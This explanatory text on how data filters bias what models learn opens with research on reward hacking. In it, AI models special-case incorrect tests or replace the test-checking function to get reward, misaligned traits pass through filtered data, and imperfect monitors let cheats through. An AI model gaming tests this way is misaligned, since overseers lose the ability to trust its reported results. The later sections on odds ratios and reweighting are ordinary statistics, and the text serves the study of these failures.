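Every example of insecure code was bad in itself, so removing the bad responses would have left nothing to train on. A 2025 experiment with GPT-4o-mini tested a set with no bad responses. The researchers gave the model coding problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by cheating, which meant writing a special case for the wrong one. The system prompt, a standing instruction placed before each problem, encouraged the model to cheat and said it would get no reward otherwise. The model cheated in 28% of its attempts.

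The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem, chose one that a language model had judged honest, and discarded any problem without one. They then checked the solutions by hand and removed two or three cheats the judge had missed. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 solutions, keeping the reasoning that preceded the code but leaving out the system prompt.

After this training, the model cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind. Training on the same honest solutions with the system prompt left in made it cheat less, so removing the prompt caused the increase. The experiment used one kind of coding problem and a very small dataset, but a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge to recognize cheating, gave a similar result.

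### Reasoning that passes the filter

The filter checked the code, but the model also learned from the reasoning. In its reasoning for the honest solutions, the model mentioned the test cases half the time, said it intended to pass the tests in 32% of cases, and recognized that a test was wrong in 20%. In one solution, the task was to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers. The model considered adding a condition to pass the incorrect test, but decided to start with the correct logic and wrote a correct function.

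An example with invented numbers shows how such reasoning gets through the filter. Suppose that, with the system prompt present, GPT-4o-mini discusses the tests in 60% of its attempts. It cheats in 40% of those attempts and in 10% of the others, which makes 28% of all attempts, the same rate as in the experiment. Discarding the attempts that cheat lowers the share that discuss the tests from 60% to only 50%. The drop is small because the filter removes only attempts where the reasoning led to cheating or the model cheated without it, and most attempts that discuss the tests are honest.

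Suppose training teaches a model to discuss the tests in half of its attempts. The outcome depends on how often the model discussed them before training.

| Model before training | Discusses the tests | Cheats before training | Cheats after training | Cheats after, if training also makes each kind of attempt a quarter less likely to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seldom discusses tests | 10% | 13% | 25% | 19% |
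| Discusses them as often as GPT-4o-mini did with the prompt | 60% | 28% | 25% | 19% |
| Nearly always discusses them | 90% | 37% | 25% | 19% |

The first row matches GPT-4o-mini trained without the system prompt, and the second matches the version trained with it. The third may explain why training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheat less. Those two already cheated at high rates, so the solutions may have discussed tests less than their own reasoning did. All the models cheated more after training without the system prompt than after training with it.

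Under this explanation, the missing prompt matters more than the missing cheats. The prompt caused the model to think about the tests. If the prompt stays in the data, a model can learn to think about tests when a prompt asks for it. If the developer deletes it, the same reasoning appears in response to an ordinary request, and the model learns it as a general habit. The dose of contrast agent played a similar role in the simulated tumour scans, where the bias also depended on whether the developer recorded a cause of what the model saw.

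*Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* tests the reverse procedure, in which a model generates responses under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and is then trained on them under prompts that permit it. This reduced several kinds of cheating, including writing special cases to pass incorrect tests. Reversing the difference between the two prompts reversed the effect, which supports the view that this difference causes it.

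A more direct test would be to train on the code without the reasoning. If the reasoning is responsible, most of the increase should disappear. The researchers agreed that this test would be valuable but had not run it.

### Traits that no reader can see

Alternatively, the honest solutions may have carried a tendency to cheat that no filter could detect. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, call this subliminal learning. They instructed a model to prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these numbers. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

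Misalignment can also pass from one model to another through number sequences. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sequences from a model instructed to be evil, and left the instruction out of the training data. GPT-4o showed emergent misalignment, but the sequences often contained numbers such as 666 and 911, which a reader could have noticed. Cloud and colleagues instead generated sequences with a model fine-tuned on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the filtered data still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time.

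In the experiment most like the coding one, they had the insecure-code model write out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. Even after they removed every wrong answer and every sign of misalignment in the reasoning, students trained on what remained gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved models.

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that partly explains this. If a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step, then a student that takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, will almost always move in a direction that agrees with the teacher's. This holds whatever the outputs visibly contain, so a filter based on visible content has no basis for choosing which examples to drop.

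The theorem assumes that the teacher and student models start from the same weights, and in most of the experiments traits passed only between models that did. They passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share their initial weights, but not between other pairs of different models. Subliminal learning therefore can't fully explain the coding experiment, in which GPT-4o learned to cheat from the solutions of GPT-4o-mini, a different model. Some of that effect must have come from content that both models could use. Cheating increased most in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have contributed there.

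*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt that hidden traits are a general danger. In open-weight models, the effect depended on the rank of the LoRA correction, which limits how many independent parts the correction can have. A preference for eagles transferred only weakly at rank 8 and most strongly at rank 64. The transfer weakened again at very high ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained.

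The system prompt also mattered. In one test, the Qwen model named wolves in 50.4% of responses when the researchers used the same system prompt as in training, but in only 12.9% when they removed it. The original rate was 8.9%. Africa and Mani tried to include subliminal learning in their study of consistency training, but dropped it because they couldn't produce it reliably. But these results concern open-weight models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes GPT models for its customers, so we don't know whether the same limits apply to the GPT experiments.

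### Problems that the filter removes

The filter may also have had a more familiar selection effect. Models are more likely to cheat on some problems than on others. If the filter removed the problems where cheating was likely, the remaining solutions would come from problems where cheating was hard, and talking about the tests might be as close to cheating as a model could get.

The sampling procedure makes this unlikely to be the main cause. If the model cheats on a problem 90% of the time, that problem would have a 10% chance of staying in the data after a single attempt. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one honest solution rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. For a problem on which the model cheats 70% of the time, it is 97%. Only the problems on which the model cheats most often would have become much rarer.

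Fine-tuning data can teach bad behaviour through good examples if a kind of situation is missing. To create models that agree with users' mistakes, Africa and Mani fine-tuned them on conversations in which the assistant confirmed a user's correct answer to a problem about greatest common divisors. The resulting models also confirmed wrong answers. A curator could produce the same dataset by discarding all conversations in which the user made a mistake. This clearly violates positivity, since "check the answer" and "agree with the user" lead to the same response in every example.

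Africa and Mani also separated the effect of choosing among a model's outputs from that of training on any of them. They proved that keeping the highest-scoring of several responses increases misbehaviour if higher-scoring responses are more often bad, and reduces it if they are less often bad. In most of their tests, the rate of bad responses varied by less than ten percentage points between low and high scores. Choosing among responses should therefore have made little difference, but the trained models' behaviour changed considerably.

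Training on a single response to each prompt, with no selection, still reduced cheating in 70% of runs. Agreement with users' mistakes was the exception. It barely changed after training on single responses (−0.7 percentage points), but rose by 4.2 points after training on the responses in which the model was most confident. The origin of the text therefore seems to matter more than the filter in many cases, including the coding experiment, but not in all.

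### Screening out cheats during reinforcement learning

If honest solutions generally taught cheating, removing detected cheats from reinforcement learning should also fail to prevent it. Another group of researchers tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on programming problems from the website LeetCode. A loophole let the model replace the function that tested its code with one that always passed. Before training, it did so, or tried to, in 0.09% of attempts. Cheating became the dominant behaviour in every run within about 80 to 100 training steps, and the trained models cheated 79% of the time.

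The researchers then excluded from training any attempt that a monitor flagged as cheating. With a perfectly accurate monitor, the trained models cheated only 0.9% of the time. They also solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Penalizing flagged attempts instead of removing them kept cheating at about zero.

The two experiments are compatible. In this one, the model generated its attempts under the same prompt it was trained on, so there was no later-deleted instruction to fill even the honest attempts with talk of cheating. The researchers had also turned off the model's reasoning, which left less for a filter that checks only outcomes to miss. And the original model hardly ever cheated, so the filter only had to keep it from learning to.

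The result depended heavily on the screen's accuracy. When a language model served as the monitor, it was right only about half the time during training, and cheating became dominant in two of three screened runs. A monitor that raises many false alarms also removes honest attempts, so the few cheats it misses make up a larger share of what remains. Those cheats receive the full reward, while most honest attempts at hard problems fail.

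Penalties could fail in a similar way. Correct code earned 3.5 points, while wrong code in the right format earned 0.5. If a monitor catches 90% of cheats and cuts their reward to 0.5, a cheat still earns 0.8 points on average (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5). An honest failure earns only 0.5, so cheating can still become more common.

Even the perfect screen flagged an attempt only if the code failed the real tests and passed the model's own, so a model that wrote correct code and also replaced the test function kept its reward. Such attempts became more common during training, and outright cheating gradually increased too, although the screen caught every case of it. The model was learning to replace the test function, a habit that leads to cheating, from attempts in which its code was already correct, much as GPT-4o-mini learned from reasoning about tests it did not go on to exploit. This hardly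 happened with the penalty, probably because a penalty pushes the model away from cheating and whatever accompanies it, while a screened attempt does not push the model in any direction.

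## What can be checked or corrected before training?

A developer who still has the discarded data can measure what a filter did before training a model on the rest. The theory suggests this procedure:

1. Write down everything the filter responds to, including what it responds to by accident.
2. Label a random sample of the discarded data and another of the kept data, and estimate the keep rate for each combination of suspected proxy and label.
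3. Compute the selection odds ratio and look for empty combinations.
4. Judge how easy the proxy is to learn compared with the core feature.
5. Predict where the model will fail, then test the trained model on counter-examples restored from the discarded data.

### Measuring what a filter removes

A filter's purpose is a poor guide to what text it flags. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter to remove text about AI from a language model's training data. The filter was deliberately broad so that it would miss very little, and it flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data, presumably including some text that wasn't about AI. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) examined quality filters trained to distinguish Wikipedia pages or similar text from random web pages. These filters left most toxic text in place. They also removed mentions of people unevenly, although they weren't designed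 to, and affected mentions of men most.

For the second step, suppose the online shop has 40,000 reviews instead of 400, and its moderators delete delivery complaints at the same rate as before. They keep 30,000 reviews and delete 10,000. Staff then label 1,000 of the kept reviews and 1,000 of the deleted ones.

| | Delivery, positive | Delivery, negative | No delivery, positive | No delivery, negative |
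|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample of kept reviews | 300 | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Sample of deleted reviews | 100 | 700 | 100 | 100 |
| Estimated total kept | 9,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Estimated total deleted | 1,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Keep rate | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The selection odds ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 3.5 for samples of this size. With 100 labels from each pile, the interval would be about 1.9 to 4.7, which is still enough to show that the moderators created an association.

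Both samples have to be random, and each text in them has to be annotated for both the proxy and the label. *Data Caricatures* (2025) ran 16 automated filters on texts in African American Language, first using web text that also included mainstream English and then using texts from other sources. A test like this can show whether a filter favours one dialect, but a developer who worries that a model will link the dialect with hostility would also need to know what share of hostile texts and what share of friendly texts the filter keeps in each dialect.

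This step is sometimes impossible because the discarded data no longer exist. The developers of the Salamandra language models excluded every web document with a quality score below 0.8 and did not keep the original raw data (*Salamandra Technical Report*, 2025).

A combination that doesn't appear in a sample may still appear in the dataset. If a sample of 1,000 kept reviews contains no delivery complaints, the full set of 30,000 could still contain about 90. When a program can recognize the proxy, searching the whole kept set is better than sampling it.

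### From the odds ratio to a prediction

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested how well the association between proxy and label in a selected dataset predicts a model's failures. They studied methods that shrink a dataset by scoring each example and keeping the hardest, the easiest or some other subset. One score measures how far a trained model's prediction is from the correct label. Examples that contradict the proxy tend to be hard, so this score depends on the proxy even though nobody intended to select on it.

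One measure of the association between a proxy and a class divides the proxy's frequency within the class by its frequency in the whole dataset, and takes the highest value. In a set of car images where certain objects usually appeared beside certain cars, a random tenth of the data scored 1.92, the hardest tenth 1.54 and the easiest tenth 2.0. If the two kinds of object are equally common, the maximum is 2.0, so keeping only the easiest images removed practically every exception to this pattern.

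The models often failed as the theory predicts. Waterbirds is a set of bird images in which the background usually matches the type of bird. When the researchers kept 40% of the images, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 75% if they kept the hardest images, 58% if they chose at random and 30% if they kept the easiest. But across ten datasets, keeping the hardest examples beat random selection in six, tied in one and did worse in three. One of the three was CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity. Its hardest examples had a weaker spurious association than a random selection but produced a less reliable model (63% against 77%).

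Two further results suggest that the odds ratio doesn't capture the effects of how many exceptions remain or how hard the selected examples are. Random selection keeps all groups at the same rate, so the association stays the same on average. Yet accuracy on the worst group fell as randomly selected Waterbirds subsets got smaller. Fewer exceptions remained, which made them easier to memorize. In small datasets with the same number of examples from each group, choosing the hardest examples within each group gave results similar to or worse than choosing at random, probably because some very hard examples are mislabelled or too unusual to teach the model much.

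For the fourth step, a developer can briefly train a small version of the intended model on the kept data. If the small model makes far more errors on exceptions than on typical examples, it has probably learned the proxy first. It should have the same design as the final model, because Park and colleagues' two networks responded very differently to the same textures.

The prediction in the last step should be specific enough to be proved wrong. The shop could predict that its model will mistake a larger share of the restored delivery complaints for praise than of the other deleted complaints. The comparison is with other deleted complaints because moderators may have deleted unusually angry or confusing reviews, which would be hard for any model to classify. If the prediction holds, the shop can remove the mention of delivery from the same complaints to see whether the word causes the mistakes.

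### Weighting the examples that remain

Inverse-probability weighting is the standard correction when the keep rates are known. Each kept example gets a weight of one divided by its keep rate, so that it also stands in for similar examples that the filter removed. In the original set of 400 reviews, this gives:

| Reviews | Kept | Keep rate | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, positive | 90 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 100 |
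| Delivery, negative | 30 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 100 |
| No delivery, positive | 90 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 100 |
| No delivery, negative | 90 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 100 |

The odds ratio is 1 again, as it was before the moderators started. If delivery had been associated with the verdict in the original reviews, these weights would have restored that association too. The weights Makar and colleagues used on labels and proxies would instead remove it.

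Weighting makes estimates less precise. An average estimated from the 300 weighted reviews is about as precise as one from 240 unweighted reviews, because so much depends on the 30 complaints. The keep rates also have to be accurate. A developer who put the keep rate for delivery complaints at 0.2 instead of 0.3 would count 150 of them instead of 100, and delivery would seem to indicate an unhappy customer. Finally, the 30 remaining complaints have to resemble the 70 missing ones. If moderators kept only the polite complaints, the weighted data would represent 100 polite complaints and no furious ones.

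Weighting also needs positivity. If the moderators had deleted every delivery complaint, there would be none left to weight, and the calculation would be zero divided by zero.

### Why a large network may ignore the weights

Weights matter most when a model is too simple to fit all the data well. A straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits best. When Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict smoking in people of a different age group, weighting improved the predictions of a linear model but worsened those of a more flexible one. The flexible model had already captured the relationship at all ages, so the weights only made its estimates noisier.

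A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, most of the weighted networks labeled about the same share of test images "dog" as the unweighted network did. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on an image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point, although the 82% figure used a majority vote of nine runs for each weighting. The effect of the weights also faded when the researchers fine-tuned BERT to recognize paraphrases.

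Examples that a network already classifies confidently have almost no influence on gradient descent, even when their weight is multiplied by 3.33. The wide-margin solution that linear models approach also depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. If a network has memorized the shop's 30 delivery complaints, tripling their weight does little to change what it learns.

L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights inside the network, restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same. As Byrd and Lipton point out, the strength of the correction then depends on a setting unrelated to the keep rates. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does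 Not Improve Over ERM* that a broad class of weighting methods brings very large models close to the solution of ordinary training, and that regularization too weak to affect training accuracy much doesn't change this.

These results come from networks trained until they fit all their data. Weights on training examples may have more effect on a language model that is trained only once on most of its pretraining text, as they did on the cat and dog networks early in training, but none of these experiments tested that.

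The alternative is to discard more data. Keeping 30 reviews from each group would leave 120 reviews and an odds ratio of 1, so the network would have no majority pattern to fit before the exceptions. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites one study in which discarding data worked for very large models when weighting failed, and another in which the two methods did about equally well on common benchmarks. If the shop still has the deleted complaints, restoring them would be better than either method.

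### When can the kept data give the right answer?

Recoverability is the question of whether a relationship in the whole population can be computed from selected data, given the causal diagram. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, proved that P(Y | X) is recoverable from the selected data alone if and only if

S is independent of Y given X.

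If selection is independent of Y given X, P(Y | X) is the same in the kept data as in the population and needs no correction. Otherwise, no method can recover P(Y | X) without further data or assumptions, however many of the kept examples it uses.

The proof uses two populations that produce identical kept data. Suppose half of one shop's reviews are positive, and a filter keeps 80% of the positive ones and 40% of the negative ones. Two thirds of the kept reviews are then positive. At another shop, two thirds of all reviews are positive and the filter ignores the verdict. The kept reviews have the same share of positives at both shops, so no calculation from the kept reviews alone can give the true share for each shop. The odds ratio between a feature and the verdict is still recoverable here, as in a case-control study.

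Outside data can help even if they don't include the label. Let C be a set of other variables that the developer has recorded in the kept data and can also measure, together with X, in the whole population. If S is independent of Y given X and C, then

P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, C, S = 1) × P(C | X),

where the sum runs over the values of C. The first factor comes from the kept data and the second from outside.

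For example, suppose a filter removes most angry reviews, whether or not they are positive. Among reviews that mention delivery, it keeps 90% of the calm ones and 15% of the angry ones. In the kept data, 70% of the calm reviews and 20% of the angry ones are positive, and since nine in ten of the kept reviews are calm, 65% are positive overall. The shop can correct this figure without knowing how many of the deleted reviews were positive, because it recorded that 60% of all incoming reviews about delivery were calm. The correct share is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 50%.

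McMilin applied the condition to her diagram of Wikipedia biographies and found that it fails, because a sentence that mentions only a date and a person doesn't reveal the person's access to resources. She suggests census or employment data as outside sources, but doubts that reweighting what the models had learned would be enough.

A network may learn a shortcut even when the condition holds. The curator of the animal photographs left P(Y | X) unchanged for the pictures that remained, but a network trained on them can still use the grass. A distribution is recoverable if someone could compute it from the data, but a network trained on that data may compute something else.

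### How strong would the selection have to be?

If the discarded data are gone and no outside source exists, a developer can still ask how strong the selection would have to be to explain an association. This is called sensitivity analysis. In *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, Smith and VanderWeele (2018) assume that selection is unrelated to the outcome once the exposure and some hidden factor are known. The factor by which selection exaggerates a risk ratio is then at most

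[a₁b₁ / (a₁ + b₁ − 1)] × [a₀b₀ / (a₀ + b₀ − 1)].

Here a₁ and a₀ are the largest ratios by which the hidden factor changes the risk among exposed and unexposed people, respectively. For exposed people, b₁ is the factor's prevalence among those in the study divided by its prevalence among those missing from it. For unexposed people, b₀ is the prevalence among those missing divided by the prevalence among those in the study.

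For example, a Brazilian study linked Zika infection in pregnancy to microcephaly, an abnormally small head, with an odds ratio of 73.1. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion, which may depend on both infection and access to medical care. If poor access doubles the risk of microcephaly in both infected and uninfected pregnancies, and b₁ and b₀ are 1.7 and 1.5, the bound is 1.51, so the true ratio is at least 73.1 / 1.51 = 48.4.

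They also calculate how large all four numbers would have to be, if they were equal, to explain an observed risk ratio R completely:

√R + √(R − √R).

For the Zika study the answer is 16.6, which is implausibly large for a difference in medical care. Among the shop's kept reviews, 75% of those that mention delivery are positive, compared with 50% of the others, so R is 1.5 and the answer is only 1.75. A fairly weak hidden factor could account for that association.

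Smith and VanderWeele's bound can be much wider than necessary when few cases are missing. *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias* (Zetterstrom, Sjölander and Waernbaum, 2025) tightens it by using the keep rates for exposed and unexposed people, which can be calculated without knowing the outcomes. The shop kept 60% of reviews that mention delivery and 90% of the others. Suppose a developer assumes that, among reviews that mention delivery, positive ones are at most 1.5 times as common in the kept reviews as in the deleted ones, and that among the others they are at most 1.5 times as common in the deleted reviews as in the kept ones. Smith and VanderWeele's bound then allows a true ratio as low as 0.67. Under the tighter bound, at least 0.75 × (0.6 + 0.4 / 1.5) = 65% of all delivery reviews are positive and at most 52.5% of the others are, so the ratio is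 at least 1.24.

The developer would wrongly conclude that part of the association is real. Only 10 of the 80 deleted delivery reviews were positive, so positive reviews were six times as common among the kept delivery reviews as among the deleted ones, not 1.5 times as the developer assumed. With the correct figure, the lower bound on the share of positive delivery reviews falls to 50%, which is the true share. Sensitivity analysis shows what follows from a guess about the missing data, but not whether the guess is right. The developer could have checked the guess by labelling a few dozen deleted reviews.

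Frauen and colleagues recommend similar methods for the human preferences used to train chatbots, because some answers are more likely than others to reach an annotator.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

The methods described so far require the developer to name the proxy. UNMASK, by Ravuru and Srivastava, also tries to find candidate proxies. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes superficial patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps a pattern only if it is associated with the same label in two separate parts of the data. It then checks whether the trained classifier predicts that label too often for texts that contain the pattern but have a different correct label. Finally, it edits the pattern out of individual texts to see whether the prediction changes.

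On MNLI, the search recovered several known shortcuts, such as predicting that the first sentence supports the second because they share many words. Models did not always rely on strongly associated patterns. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. The method also found ten strongly associated patterns in each of two sets of film reviews. It could test 13 of the 20, and the classifier relied on none of those 13.

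The researchers also used the confirmed patterns to reduce reliance on shortcuts. Their best method combined inverse-probability weighting with a second model that learns only the shortcuts, so that the main model learns them less. On HANS, a test set in which word overlap is often misleading, this method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.58 percentage points, to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.08 points. Without the weighting, BERT still reached 63.8%. That 1.2-point difference is well within the variation between runs, so most of the gain came from the second model.

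In CivilComments, mentions of identity groups are associated with toxicity. Researchers retrained only BERT's final layer on balanced groups defined by the patterns their search had found. Accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% earlier researchers achieved with groups labelled by hand. The search found patterns for six of the eight identity groups without any of them being specified in advance, but missed "male" and "female".

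The edits are good but imperfect evidence. In a check of 100 edited texts, 94 kept their correct label. Edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured change may overstate the effect of any one pattern.

UNMASK also depends on which examples the filter kept, because its first check of the classifier needs some in which the pattern is present but the label contradicts it. If the filter removed all of these, a developer would have to restore or write some before the check could work.

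### Proxies that nobody thought of

A developer can't tabulate a proxy that nobody has thought of. Listing more properties helps only up to a point, because twenty yes-or-no properties have more than a million combinations, and a dataset of moderate size will have no examples of most of them, even without filtering. The developer can check pairs of properties instead, but may miss an association that appears only when three or more occur together.

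Automatic searches add to the list but don't complete it. UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can recognize, so it misses many differences in topic and style. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) search for unexpected associations in models that match images to text. They use one model to caption every image and another to list the things the captions mention. They then compare the images that rank highest for a query with the whole collection. In one model, the highest-ranked faces for "good" were disproportionately smiling. When they repeated a search for "person" on a second set of photographs, 14 of 15 associations had the same direction.

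This comparison can work even if the captions are inaccurate. If captions mention a feature in a share t of the images that contain it and a share f of those that don't, and both shares are the same in the two groups of images, the expected difference in how often the groups' captions mention the feature is (t − f) times the difference in how often their images contain it. Caption errors therefore shrink the difference but don't reverse it, as long as t is larger than f. Before training, a developer could also compare the captions of kept and discarded images with the same label. But a caption is unlikely to mention the contrast of an X-ray or a single coloured pixel, both of which networks have used as shortcuts.

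Some remedies can be used without identifying the proxy. Minimax regret training searches for levels where an agent does badly, and GRASP blocks the largest part of a fine-tuning correction, whatever that part represents. Independence constraints, however, work only for recorded proxies.

A simple precaution is to set aside a random sample before any filter runs. Suppose a model has learned to call a review positive whenever it mentions delivery and negative otherwise. It would be right on 60% of the shop's kept reviews but only 50% of the unfiltered ones, so the developer could see that something was wrong even if nobody had suspected the word "delivery". Once someone did, the developer could use the same sample to estimate the missing keep rates. The sample would have to be large to reveal rare failures. If the counter-examples make up one review in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 will contain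 one on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none.
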